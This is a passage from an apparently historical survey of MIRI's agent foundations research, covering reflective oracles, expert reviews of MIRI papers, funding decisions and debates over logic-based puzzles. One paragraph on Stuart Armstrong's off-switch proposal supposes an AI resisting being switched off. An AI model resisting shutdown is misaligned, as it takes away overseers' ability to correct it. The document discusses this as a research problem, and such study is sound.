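The result for repeated games is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a best response that involves no randomizing, yet players who care almost entirely about the current round of matching pennies end up choosing heads or tails at close to even odds. John Nachbar's impossibility theorems had suggested that this couldn't happen. They rest on the assumption that, roughly, for every randomized strategy in the set, the set also contains a deterministic strategy whose moves the randomized one makes with at least some minimum probability. Wyeth and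 colleagues show that their set violates this assumption.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young make an argument that is harder to dismiss. In their version of matching pennies, nature adds a tiny random real number to each payoff. A rational player randomizes only if both actions have exactly the same expected value, which now has probability zero. So the players don't randomize, and either they fail to predict each other or they fail to exploit what they predict. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set is countable and doesn't allow arbitrary real payoffs. They add that O can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal, through the probability it assigns for machines that never halt.

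The reply removes the contradiction, but it also shows that the equilibrium is delicate, because the players' indifference between heads and tails depends partly on how O treats programs that never output anything. That treatment has no obvious counterpart in people or real programs, so this part of the solution looks like an artifact of the formalism.

### Where the coordination comes from

The results for players of equal power also assume that everyone queries the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and admit that it is hard to see how to justify it.

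A simple case is two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road. Each can keep left or right, and they pass safely only if they choose the same side. The first driver in effect asks O whether the second will keep right with probability above one half, and the second asks the same about the first. O can consistently answer yes to both, no to both, or each at random with even odds, and for each of these patterns there is a reflective oracle that produces it.

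If the first driver uses an oracle that answers yes and the second uses one that answers no, the first keeps right, the second keeps left, and they crash. Yet each oracle is correct about a world in which everyone uses it, and each driver reasons correctly from its answer. Modal agents had the same difficulty with bargaining.

For games played once, giving the players a shared oracle assumes the coordination one might have wanted the model to explain. This is hard to avoid because, by the theorem linking oracles to Nash equilibria, fixing O's answers to the players' queries also fixes an equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues complain that classical game theory gives no clear reason why players should learn to play any particular equilibrium. Yet they describe a reflective oracle as selecting a commonly known fixed point of the players' beliefs about each other, and the choice of fixed point is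 just as unexplained.

Fallenstein and colleagues made the narrower claim that game theory doesn't need to give players a special status, and that claim holds up. Their agents treat opponents as part of the environment, reason about them without contradiction, and still reach equilibrium.

Limit-computability doesn't solve the sharing problem either. The search for an oracle involves arbitrary choices, such as the order of the queries and which consistent assignment to try first. Two designers who made these choices differently could end up with different oracles, much as Howard and McAfee ended up with incompatible cooperative programs.

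The assumption that players share an oracle matters less when they learn over many rounds. Every computable strategy is in a player's set, whichever oracle defines that set, so the player can learn to predict a computable opponent that has no oracle. Sharing becomes necessary when the opponent is as powerful as the player, the case AIXI couldn't handle, because an opponent with a different oracle may use a strategy outside the player's set. The two drivers might still learn to avoid each other after a few collisions, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

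A common oracle is more natural in some settings. Fallenstein and colleagues imagine a world whose physical laws query O, so that everyone in it can use the same one. Wyeth and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that members of a common culture or parts of a single mind might share an oracle. The cultural example is only partly reassuring, because people need to coordinate to have a common culture in the first place. Wyeth and colleagues have a stronger case with a single agent that predicts itself, because it can use one oracle for its beliefs about itself and about everything else.

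### Recent use in theories of self-predicting agents

Recent work has mostly taken up this last case. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own future choices as well as its environment. It plans only one step ahead, picking the action that looks best assuming its later actions will follow its model of its own behaviour. Their argument that this works required the agent's real strategy to be among those it considers possible, but they didn't construct a set of strategies with this property. Wyeth and colleagues show that reflective oracles provide such a set.

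*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which shares at least one author with that paper, calls the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)" approach to agents that are part of their world. It bases this on the version's limit-computability, which yields an algorithm that one can stop at any time for a provisional answer. A serious limitation it names is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the theory would treat an agent that improves its own reasoning.

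The most ambitious use of a reflective oracle is in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper. Its agents have beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, and they predict their own actions together with what they will observe. Such an agent's choice gives it evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it expects the copy to match its move, so it cooperates.

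The 2015 agents defect in the same situation because they use the causal method and don't treat their own action as evidence. Reflective oracles are compatible with either approach, so whether agents that use them cooperate depends on the agents' decision theory.

Meulemans and colleagues face a version of the grain of truth problem. They need a set of universes that includes all the computable ones and the ones their own agents inhabit. They show that reflective oracles solve this problem, but they dislike the arbitrary probabilities assigned to machines that don't halt, because these end up in the agents' predictions. They concede that this does little harm when the true environment is computable.

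The reflective universal inductor is an alternative. Its oracle answers questions about a single predictor, such as "after this sequence of bits, is the probability that the next bit is 1 greater than p?" The predictor is a weighted average over all machines that can query this oracle, excluding the probability of not halting. Another self-consistency argument proves that such an oracle exists.

The alternative has two drawbacks. An agent can make only a limited number of queries for each action, so it can plan a chosen number of steps ahead but not over an infinite future. All agents that use the oracle must also start from the same prior beliefs, whereas a reflective oracle allows different ones, so the change strengthens the sharing assumption. Meulemans and colleagues give a reason for agents to expect others to resemble them. A universe whose agents have similar programs has a shorter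 description than one whose agents are all different, so a prior that favours simplicity gives the universe of similar agents more weight. This supports a belief in similar agents, but it doesn't explain how separately built agents would come to have the same oracle.

Later research has made more use of reflective oracles than of modal agents. Meulemans and colleagues call the oracle construction a landmark, rely on it for one of their central results, and improve it. Still, few researchers use reflective oracles, and the same names recur. Hutter co-wrote both the Google paper and the revised grain of truth paper, the second of them with two of the theory's original developers. All the uses are also theoretical, and concern what ideal agents with unlimited computation would do. People who study AIXI and its relatives now use the theory as a tool, but it hasn't yet guided the design of a learning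 system that anyone has built.

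## How outside experts received the puzzles

An exact puzzle should be usable by people who don't share its author's reasons for posing it. A logician with no interest in AI can check the argument about two FairBots, and a game theorist can use a reflective oracle without having read about self-modifying agents. Some of the best evidence on whether MIRI's work reached such people comes from 2016, when the foundation Open Philanthropy was deciding how much to give MIRI and had experts review some of MIRI's papers.

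The reviews measure whether outsiders understood the question, whether they could check the answer, and whether they thought it mattered. A paper could do well on one of these and badly on another.

### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate because it often falls outside any academic subfield and few people clearly have the background to judge it. MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Four of the foundation's technical advisers reviewed the results that had been written up, with two advisers per paper. They were Paul Christiano, who had co-written the modal-agents paper, Jacob Steinhardt, who had criticized that work in 2013, and the machine learning researchers Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. The foundation also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as external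 reviewers, although its paper-by-paper account adds up to only seven external reviews. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

The foundation asked the external reviewers to judge whether a paper's argument was sound, how new its results were, how hard they would be for someone else to obtain, and how much they added to the understanding of reasoning under deductive limits. It left the papers' relevance to AI risk for its own advisers to judge.

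Open Philanthropy published the reviews of three papers, of which only the HOL paper, on how a proof system can justify trust in an embedded copy of itself, concerns provability. *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* are about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and the results of computations. The two remaining results, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy and a presentation of logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up, were also about assigning such probabilities. None of the five was about modal agents or spurious proofs.

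Soares listed the grain of truth paper among MIRI's top five results, but Open Philanthropy decided not to review it because it didn't meet other criteria. The foundation had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, and it wanted to avoid older work that Christiano might have co-written. The only published reviews of the provability models are therefore one external review and two internal ones, all of the same paper.

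### Following the question and checking the answer

The external reviewer of the HOL paper called it "exceptionally well-written" and had no doubt that others could build on it if they knew proof assistants well. Only an estimated 20 or so people could begin such a project immediately, because the work requires both metamathematics and software engineering. According to the reviewer, universities could train only a few PhD students a year in both, and mostly directed them to more fashionable topics. So although the problem was stated exactly enough for anyone to take up in principle, very few people had the skills to work on it. Even this reviewer presumed, rather than checked, that Fallenstein and Kumar had tested their software on a variety of cases.

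*Asymptotic Convergence* received the closest review. It concerns a forecaster who predicts the results of computations and learns the answers after increasingly long delays. One external reviewer went through the main proof and found several gaps in a lemma on which the central theorem depends. The reviewer concluded that the proof did not establish the result as written, but could probably be repaired with considerable effort. Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor, a co-author, published clarifications of the disputed steps, and MIRI updated the paper. The paper's exactness was a clear benefit here, because it let someone outside the project identify where the argument failed.

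The same reviewer asked why the paper ignored the simplest standard method, which averages several forecasters and gives more weight to those that have done well so far. Soares replied that the paper contains an example built to show that this method fails. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose results come in batches of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and one fair coin flip decides every result in a batch. The forecaster sees the results only when the batch is over, so the right forecast is always 50%. But if the batch of 1,000 comes up heads, a rule that always predicts heads has been wrong at most 110 times in 1,110. Its total squared error is at most 110, while the correct rule's is 0.25 per result, or 277.5 in all. The standard method therefore puts nearly all its weight on "always heads" for the next 10,000 predictions, and there is a 50% chance that "always heads" is wrong on all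 of them.

One external reviewer found a subtle error in a conditional expectation but missed why the paper needed an unusual method. Soares accepted some of the blame, because MIRI's researchers came from outside the subfield and had used stranger notation than they needed. The other external reviewer read the example but doubted that it justified giving up the standard measure of performance. That reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The first thought an expert might need a couple of weeks, and a month or two for a correct write-up.

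Reviewers had less trouble following *Inductive Coherence*. It describes a procedure for estimating the probabilities of mathematical statements. The estimates improve the longer it runs, and they respect certain logical relations between the statements along the way. One external reviewer found the theorems apparently correct and the writing clear, but couldn't see why anyone should want the property the paper defines. The algorithm's running time is also doubly exponential, and 2 to the power 2ⁿ already exceeds 10³⁰⁰ when n is 10. Someone who stopped the procedure early couldn't tell how close its estimate was to the final value.

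The second external reviewer of that paper asked for natural examples in which the new algorithm gives sensible probabilities and older methods don't. Soares conceded that the paper should have included some, and supplied one. PA has infinitely many induction axioms, and some older methods treat each as an independent guess. If each axiom had a 99% chance of being true, the chance that the first 1,000 were all true would be about 1 in 23,000, and the chance for all of them would be zero, so such a method rules out the possibility that PA's axioms hold. Without such an example, the reviewers could see what the paper proved but had to guess why MIRI wanted the result.

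### Whether the work mattered

The external reviewer who saw no use for the property in *Inductive Coherence* had also looked at two or three other MIRI papers, "not very carefully", and had much the same reaction. The reviewer was unexcited by the particular problems but quite enthusiastic about the general area, and was doing research on how to make good decisions with limited computation. The reviewer thus accepted the informal problem but criticized its formalization. This criticism can't be treated as a judgment of the provability puzzles, because the reviewer didn't name the other papers and advised readers to take the remark with a huge grain of salt.

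Soares answered that MIRI deliberately chose questions that didn't suit established methods, hoping that some deep problems were awkward but not especially hard. He called its best results "low-hanging fruit on strange branches" and gave the use of Löb's theorem and reflective oracles in game theory as examples.

An internal reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* preferred to start from systems that already work. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, estimates the chance of winning from each board position. If it has a winning strategy from one position, it should also rate as winning any earlier position from which it can reach that one. This is a counterpart of logical coherence, and the reviewer expected studying it to easily yield stronger results than the paper's. But the reviewer cared more about whether a system behaves reasonably with a fixed amount of computation. A program can miss many patterns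 and still be safe if its confidence is well calibrated, while one that behaves perfectly in the limit may be dangerously overconfident when it has to act. Soares replied that this was good research, but that machine learning researchers would probably do it without MIRI.

The HOL paper did best on the first two measures but got a mediocre result on the third, relevance to AI safety. One internal reviewer rated it "fairly typical" of proposed research in the field, and the other rated it below average, for the reasons given in the section on successors.

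Open Philanthropy judged overall that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on agent foundations. It also concluded, tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research the foundation might support, though some advisers thought versions of the agenda could be very valuable if someone pursued them effectively. Its advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. They compared all the reviewed output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Reviewers were generally unimpressed, but Open Philanthropy named the HOL paper as a notable exception.

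The foundation still gave MIRI $500,000, despite strong reservations about the research. The alternative was about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. Most of the reasons for giving anything had little to do with the merits of the papers, so the grant is poor evidence of what anyone thought about the models. The foundation credited MIRI with describing the problem of aligning AI with human values when few others were writing about it. It also wanted a wider range of approaches in the field, acknowledged that its own assessment could be wrong, and thought it owed MIRI something for the time its staff had spent on the review.

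### Soares's forecasts

Before the reviews came in, Soares gave probabilities that external reviewers would find each paper bad, good or merely "meh".

| Result | Bad | Meh | Good | What external reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOL paper | 25% | 65% | 10% | One review, strongly favourable |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two reviews, neither impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two reviews, both critical |
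| Kosoy's draft | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| Grain of truth paper | – | – | Over 40% | Not reviewed |

He expected the reviews of *Inductive Coherence* to resemble those from IJCAI, a large AI conference. He thought most reviewers would find it well written and correct but be unsure whether the mathematics was hard or what problem it was meant to solve. The actual reviews were close to this. He also foresaw the complaint that *Asymptotic Convergence* ignored obvious simplifications. He had said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws, but a reviewer found some.

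The HOL paper did much better than he had forecast. He had expected most reviewers not to understand it and a few to dismiss it as an attempt to do what Gödel had proved impossible. But it had only one reviewer, so the result is weak evidence about his judgment.

MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. It made this prediction before the reviews, so the prediction can't be an excuse invented after bad ones. If the prediction was correct, the reviews would be nearly worthless as evidence. The HOL review counts against it, because that reviewer was impressed by the paper as written. However, specialists in proof assistants already had a literature on systems that reason about themselves, so the reviewer could see the point of the question without help from MIRI.

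### Two weak papers and a strong successor

Soares agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was compelling on its own, but he was interested in how their methods conflicted. The method in *Inductive Coherence* respects logical relations. For instance, it never assigns probabilities that add up to more than 1 to two claims known to be incompatible. The method in *Asymptotic Convergence* learns statistical patterns, such as the roughly equal frequency of the digits of π. The straightforward way of achieving either ability interfered with the other, and attempts to combine them led to logical induction.

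In October 2017, Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI with $3.75 million over three years, mainly because a machine learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding had reviewed logical induction very positively. A year earlier, the foundation could find nobody of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical, but it now saw a much more robust case that the research might turn out to be extremely valuable.

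The 2016 reviewers may have been right about both papers and still have given a poor idea of where the research was heading, which is a weakness of judging a programme paper by paper. This does little to vindicate the provability models, though, because the result that won over this reviewer used probability instead of proof.

### Dewey's assessment

In 2017 Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his own view of what MIRI called highly reliable agent design. This research tried to describe reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way, and it included decision theory, uncertainty about logic, and trust between similar agents. Dewey estimated that if the research reached a high level of maturity while little other work on aligning AI took place, it would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned systems by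 the time anyone could build advanced AI. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for the other research that people would do.

His first reason was that he knew of no case in which someone had used a complete set of axioms for an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real one. AIXI, the ideal learning agent, was the nearest example of such a theory, and it hadn't been applicable to real systems, although two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him it inspired their work. He also doubted that anyone could approximate such theories in practice without losing their desirable properties. Even a correct description of a neural network as an approximate ideal reasoner might not help anyone understand how it fails.

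The figure fell to 10% because of a rival approach, mostly due to Christiano, of training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. Dewey was about 75% confident that this kind of research was more promising. If it worked, he thought a formal theory of agents would have little to add.

Dewey also took the small number of advocates among AI researchers as evidence against the work. He gave a good reason not to blame this on MIRI's position outside academia or its unusual way of writing. Academic researchers were publishing on other problems that MIRI had raised, such as how to specify human values and how to build a system that accepts correction.

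Dewey viewed MIRI's decision theory more favourably. He was pretty sure that it was a very significant step forward for philosophy, even though it too had few advocates in the relevant profession. In that case he did blame social dynamics and poor communication, because a very small number of philosophers had examined the decision theory seriously and thought well of it, whereas the advisers who had examined the agent-design work mostly remained unconvinced. Giving more weight to people who have looked closely is reasonable, but both groups were tiny. Dewey also didn't say whether the philosophers valued the agents that search for proofs or broader ideas that don't require provability logic, such as choosing as though one controlled every copy of one's algorithm.

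Soares replied that AIXI had limited influence partly because it combined insights the field already had. He thought Bayesian probability theory was a better comparison, since machine learning researchers do use it to justify their methods, and he expected a good theory of uncertainty about logic to be similarly useful. This argument again supports the probabilistic work more than the models built on proof. Dewey expected parts of his assessment to be wrong, and still wanted someone to fund the research at about its existing scale, because few others would.

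### Who took up the puzzles

MIRI worked hard to find collaborators. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, in 2015 it held several workshops on decision theory, uncertainty about logic and trust in successors. An online forum for the subject had already opened. When Open Philanthropy (2019) added $2.65 million over two years, MIRI's plans included summer fellowships, internships and workshops for computer scientists. These efforts don't show how many participants went on to use the models.

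Publications are better evidence that the exact statements reached specialists. The HOL paper appeared at a conference on interactive theorem proving, the first reflective-oracle paper at one on logic and rationality, and the grain of truth paper at one on uncertainty in AI. A logic journal later published a version of Critch's bounded Löb theorem. Acceptance shows that referees found a result sound and interesting enough for their field, but they can be wrong about soundness. The 2016 grain of truth paper passed review, yet Wyeth and his co-authors, two of whom had also worked on that paper, later wrote that it had neither correctly stated nor fully proved a solution to the original problem.

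People outside MIRI have mostly taken up the puzzles that already belonged to an existing field. Economists and computer scientists had studied games between programs for decades, and Oesterheld's simulating agents continue that work. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, co-wrote the paper on bounded programs and institutions. Reflective oracles appealed to researchers who already studied AIXI. The HOL paper had a co-author from Cambridge and a ready audience among users of proof assistants. Work on spurious proofs and the Löbian obstacle seems to have stayed mainly within MIRI and LessWrong, though this impression isn't based on a systematic count of citations.

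Uptake by specialists is partly a sign of quality, since they don't usually build on a model they find confused or trivial. But they are also more likely to build on a model that resembles something they already study. Even if the five-and-ten problem were the deepest of the puzzles, it might attract no specialists, because no established field had been trying to solve it.

### The end of MIRI's team

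Agent foundations was MIRI's main research focus from 2013. In 2017 MIRI turned to other research directions that involved much more engineering, and by the end of 2020 Soares wrote that this newer work, not agent foundations, had "largely failed". According to MIRI's strategy update (MIRI 2024), the agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and MIRI did not try to expand it. In 2023 MIRI shifted its priorities to policy and public communication.

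In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that the team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, increasingly doubted that such work would yield significant results in time, given how quickly AI was advancing. MIRI's leaders, who called the team's work "stellar", had considered giving it a different focus or sponsoring it as a separate group, but decided against both.

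This judgment was more about time than about whether the models were sound. Soares and Yudkowsky had by then come to believe that people with present abilities shouldn't attempt the technical problem of aligning AI, so their pessimism covered the whole field. Still, the judgment shows that after more than ten years, the programme's sponsors didn't expect it to produce something usable soon. The advisers in 2016 had said much the same about a future in which deep learning advanced quickly.

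The research continued with less support. In August 2024, Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had no funding yet. The following year, he and two co-authors published their theorems about agents that choose not to modify their later selves.

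## The objection that problems were chosen because logic could state them

A man is looking for his keys under a streetlight. A passer-by asks whether he dropped them there. No, he says, he dropped them in the park, but the light is better here. People tell this old joke about researchers who study what their tools can reach instead of what they want to know. Critics of agent foundations apply it to the puzzles about proof-searching agents. Their objection runs as follows:

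1. Researchers selected the problems because mathematical logic could express them.
2. Whatever stands out in a logical model may be a property of logic, not of agents.
3. Capable AI systems don't reason by proof.
4. So results about agents that do reason by proof need not hold for capable AI systems.

The objection supports only the conclusion that nobody should assume the results transfer. The reasons for choosing a problem can't make a theorem about it false, but they do affect how much one should expect the problem to matter for real agents. If people chose it because it seemed to matter, their choice is some evidence that it does, but if they chose it because logic could state it, someone still has to show that it matters.

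The joke is unfair to researchers in one respect, because the man knows where his keys fell, while nobody knew where a theory of agents would come from. When the location is unknown, it can be sensible to search the lit area first. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the keys are on the lit pavement, which takes 5 minutes to search, and an 80% chance that they are in the dark park, which takes two hours. Searching the pavement first adds 5 minutes four times in five and saves two hours the other time. It would be a mistake, though, to keep searching the pavement after the keys don't turn up there.

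### How far logic chose the problems

Two of the people who did this work agree that the available tools shaped it. LaVictoire accepted the streetlight comparison in 2015, and Soares gave a similar account a year later. Soares wrote that logic happens to be the main tool mathematics has for handling claims such as "this program outputs 7". MIRI was happy to use better tools as they became available. Its researchers worked on uncertainty about logical sentences mainly because a large body of theory about such sentences already existed.

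The tools mostly shaped the exact version of each problem. The informal questions are older or more general. Rapoport was discussing cooperation between rational players in the 1960s, and nobody needs logic to wonder whether to trust a successor. Soares said that MIRI's researchers usually found problems by imagining how to design an aligned AI with a computer the size of Jupiter and looking for obstacles they couldn't overcome even in principle. This procedure doesn't require logic, but it turns up more obstacles than a small group can work on. Soares said that choosing among them depended very much on mathematical intuition, which is really difficult to pass on. People trained in logic will presumably be most drawn to the obstacles that look like logic problems.

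The tiling model shows this effect. It keeps the doubt about whether a successor's proofs are sound, which logic can express, but assumes away doubts about the successor's hardware and goal.

Soares argued more ambitiously that the fit between logic and AI is no accident. Given a function that takes an AI system's next action and returns how good the universe will be if the system takes it, he wrote, the whole AI problem is to find an input that makes the output large. This requires a theory of uncertainty about what functions return, and a decision theory to determine which function correctly represents "if the system takes that action". The description is accurate, but it fits any choice. It shows that the AI problem can be stated as a problem about functions, which the critics never denied, but they doubt that this is the most useful way to state it.

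### Diagonalization without proofs

Soares responded to the charge that logic itself produces the difficulties by arguing that diagonalization isn't specific to systems based on logic. Diagonalization, the method behind the liar paradox and Gödel's theorem, takes a system meant to judge every case of some kind and constructs a case that consults the system's judgement about that case and does the opposite. Suppose a shop has software that predicts whether each customer will buy a coat. A customer who can run the software on himself and then do the reverse will make it wrong every time, whether it is a theorem prover or a neural network. Agents that used probabilities or reflective oracles had the same problem, and avoided it only by accepting small errors or by randomizing.

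This answer is good but incomplete. Diagonalization guarantees that a predictor will be wrong about some possible cases, but it doesn't determine how often an agent will meet them. The contrary customer is no threat to the shop because very few of its customers are like him. An agent that has to predict itself, or opponents who can read its code, will meet such cases more often than a shop does.

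Löb's theorem requires both diagonalization and the conditions that the provability box satisfies. People's trust in their own judgement needn't satisfy those conditions, so the Löbian obstacle may not be completely general even if paradoxes of self-reference are.

LaVictoire gave support that was easier to check for his expectation that many of the phenomena would survive in messier settings. He cited the bounded version of Löb's theorem and an example about actions the agent doesn't take. In the example, an agent occasionally lets a quantum random event choose for it, to try to find out what would happen if it acted differently. LaVictoire said that this produces causal decision theory rather than updateless decision theory.

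The problem of how to treat one's copies remains even when agents only learn from random trials. In a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of a program, a random event that makes one copy defect usually doesn't make the other defect, because each copy's random event is separate. Each copy therefore learns that it can defect while the other goes on cooperating, so both end up defecting. This example is stronger evidence against the objection than the bounded theorem, in which the programs still search for proofs.

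### If AI systems don't reason by proof

Soares and LaVictoire didn't claim that advanced AI would work like a theorem prover. Soares wrote that practical advanced systems almost certainly won't be based on logic, and that the systems he had in mind needn't be any more like theorem provers than people are. He argued that any generally intelligent system will be unable to work out everything that follows from what it knows, such as the output of a long program, so it will have to manage its uncertainty about such things. He wanted a theory of how to do this well because he doubted that people could make a system's abstract reasoning reliable without a principled understanding of it. He added that MIRI would also be trying to develop ordinary probability theory if nobody had invented it.

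In this account, a result like the Löbian obstacle is a symptom of an underlying problem with self-reference. Soares conceded that such symptoms are often easy to treat in isolation, but MIRI hoped to learn about the underlying problem from them. He also compared the work to tugging on a loose thread to see where it leads, a strategy he thought had produced many scientific breakthroughs.

Research on problems chosen because logic could state them has probably led somewhere, but research that leads nowhere looks much the same at the start. Soares seems to have seen this, since he hoped that outsiders would find MIRI's intuitions easier to judge once it had a track record of solving these problems or failing to. By that standard, MIRI's best result is logical induction, which supports the intuition that uncertainty about logic was worth studying but provides much less evidence about agents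 that act only on proofs.

### Stating a problem so that people can see it is open

In an email that Soares published with his own comments, Yudkowsky defended the research on different grounds, which don't require any theorem to transfer. He expected the techniques people eventually use in a safe AI to have very simple cores that take about three paragraphs to explain, and he wrote that the complicated aspects of current solutions would not carry over. When one of MIRI's solutions looked hard, he took that as a sign that the researchers were still confused and grasping at complicated results. He thought the research benefited the world mainly by posing understandable problems "crisply enough so that people can see they are open".

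His example was an off switch. People joke that they would like an AI to have one, but that holding it might be dangerous. Stuart Armstrong turned the joke into a research problem by proposing to make the AI indifferent to whether anybody uses the switch. If the AI expects a utility of 10 from carrying on and 3 from being switched off, for example, a bonus of 7 for being switched off would remove its reason to resist. Armstrong's original proposal failed completely, according to Yudkowsky, who still counted it as a lot of progress. A student who has seen it fail knows that something remains to be solved before anyone relies on such a switch. Yudkowsky expected a solution for agents with unlimited computing power to come next, and one that works with real machine learning methods much later.

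This is the best of the early defences because it accepts most of the objection. It also provides a test, which is that people who hear a problem stated crisply should recognize the everyday difficulty and see that they can't solve it. The five-and-ten problem passes easily, since anyone can see that the agent should take the ten and is surprised that a reasonable-looking program takes the five.

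The Löbian obstacle holds up less well against this objection. Steinhardt thought that people and program analysts already had ways around the obstacle. Some of the 2016 reviewers of MIRI's papers on probability could follow the theorems but not see why anyone wanted them. A problem can be stated precisely in logic while readers disagree about which informal problem it represents, or whether that problem is still open.

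### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Kosoy

In 2022 Yudkowsky gave a further reason for choosing problems that logic could state. He was taking part in an online discussion in which Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, wrote that MIRI had been very enthusiastic about logic and causal networks and had mostly ignored learning theory.

Yudkowsky disagreed with this description. He said MIRI had chosen some problems for their formal clarity because it didn't think other people's attempts to work without such clarity were helping much. Part of the problem, he said, was social. People with vague standards would keep going until they found a bad solution that happened to meet them. MIRI wanted to train people in areas where sharp formal criteria show that an answer is wrong, because even inexperienced thinkers can accept that kind of criticism. One participant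 added that this had explicitly been the idea at the time.

Kosoy asked whether he meant that the research had been a training exercise for harder problems or that it had been born of despair. If it was a training exercise, she thought it had served its purpose and perhaps was no longer useful, and she asked why MIRI had given up on the plan instead of moving on to the next stage. If it was born of despair, the researchers had worked on the problems they could make progress on because those offered the better chance, even though the solution probably lay elsewhere. She asked why, in that case, he had been so pessimistic from the start.

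Kosoy found the historical record encouraging because, over the past century, people had repeatedly built mathematical theories from imprecise concepts without much data. Her examples were von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility, game theory, the Church–Turing thesis about computation, information theory, complexity theory, and Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that gives more weight to simpler explanations. She thought a theory of rational agents would continue this work. She allowed that avoiding disaster from AI might be unprecedented, even if developing such a theory wasn't.

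She said that the streetlight had been useful for defining several relevant problems, but that the solutions were not under it. Her examples were decision problems like Newcomb's, trust in a successor whose choices one can't predict, and cooperation between agents who know that they reason alike. She also defended blundering in the dark. Scientists try many things, she said, some of which lead somewhere unexpected, and they learn which models were right only as results accumulate. She admitted that there might not be time for that, though she wasn't convinced of it.

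Kosoy's alternative starts from learning instead of proof. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Petillo describes her as working from first principles and exploring machine learning as a basic science, in contrast to the experimental approach of the leading AI labs. Learning theory commonly judges an agent by its regret, which is how much less reward it earned than the best available strategy would have earned in the same environment. A typical theorem limits the regret in every environment of some class. The mathematician proves this from outside the agent, so the agent never has to prove that its own reasoning is sound.

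Such theorems often assume that the agent has the true environment among its hypotheses, which is the difficulty behind the grain of truth problem. Kosoy's theory, infra-Bayesianism, allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the world. For example, a hypothesis might specify that every second digit of a sequence is 0 and leave open the other digits, which come from something too complex for the agent to model. The agent then picks the action with the best guaranteed result, so it bets on the zeros and declines even-odds bets on the other digits.

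Another participant asked Yudkowsky what he thought of infra-Bayesianism, and remarked that very few people could evaluate it, although those who discussed it seemed impressed. Kosoy has said that she knows what a theory of rational agents will look like and has a concrete path towards it, but this is still a forecast. Her judgement about logic is easier to check, and it has at least one exception. Logicians' tools produced a solution to the problem of safe cooperation between different programs, and cooperation still worked when Oesterheld replaced proof with simulation.

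It is hard to say how important training was among MIRI's motives. LaVictoire in 2015 and Soares in 2016 both said logic was used because it was convenient for proving things, and neither explanation mentioned training. Yudkowsky came closer in a 2016 email, where he hoped that future graduate students would know to avoid dangers someone had already pointed out. But warning students about known dangers is different from giving them practice at recognizing wrong answers. The fullest statement of the training rationale dates from 2022, several years after the main period of work on Löb's theorem.

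### Whether puzzles can train people without being relevant

Critch, who proved the bounded version of Löb's theorem, has rated educational value and usefulness separately. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, gave ten research areas scores out of 10 for how much they help to prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad, and for how much people who think about that risk learn from working on them. He calls the scores entirely subjective. These are half of them:

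| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 |
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 3 |

Agent foundations has the highest educational score of the ten areas. The two sets of scores are almost unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.1, so in Critch's opinion an area can teach a lot without helping much, or the reverse.

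Critch considers the field's results key to the foundations of AI safety, so the 3 does not mean he thinks the field is irrelevant. He also considers the results open to misuse. For example, a very good understanding of human decisions might help advertisers control public opinion. He thinks work aimed at real ethical problems could be extremely helpful, while an arbitrary contribution might not be.

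Critch explains the need for foundations with arithmetic. If people run a million operations that each involve an AI system making decisions, and want to be just 55% sure that none ends in catastrophe, each operation has to be about 99.99994% safe. Fallenstein had used similar reasoning to argue for formal proof, but Critch uses it to argue for understanding agents in general. He recommends applying the insights to areas such as interpretability and fairness.

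Critch gave the 8 to agent foundations as a whole, not to the logic puzzles in particular. He counts decision theory, game theory and bounded rationality as part of the field, and includes research groups at Duke and Cornell as well as MIRI, where he estimated that about half of the progress took place. He scored it highly because he thought it did the best job of questioning faulty assumptions in people's approach to the risk. That is a kind of relevance, so even his ratings don't completely separate the two.

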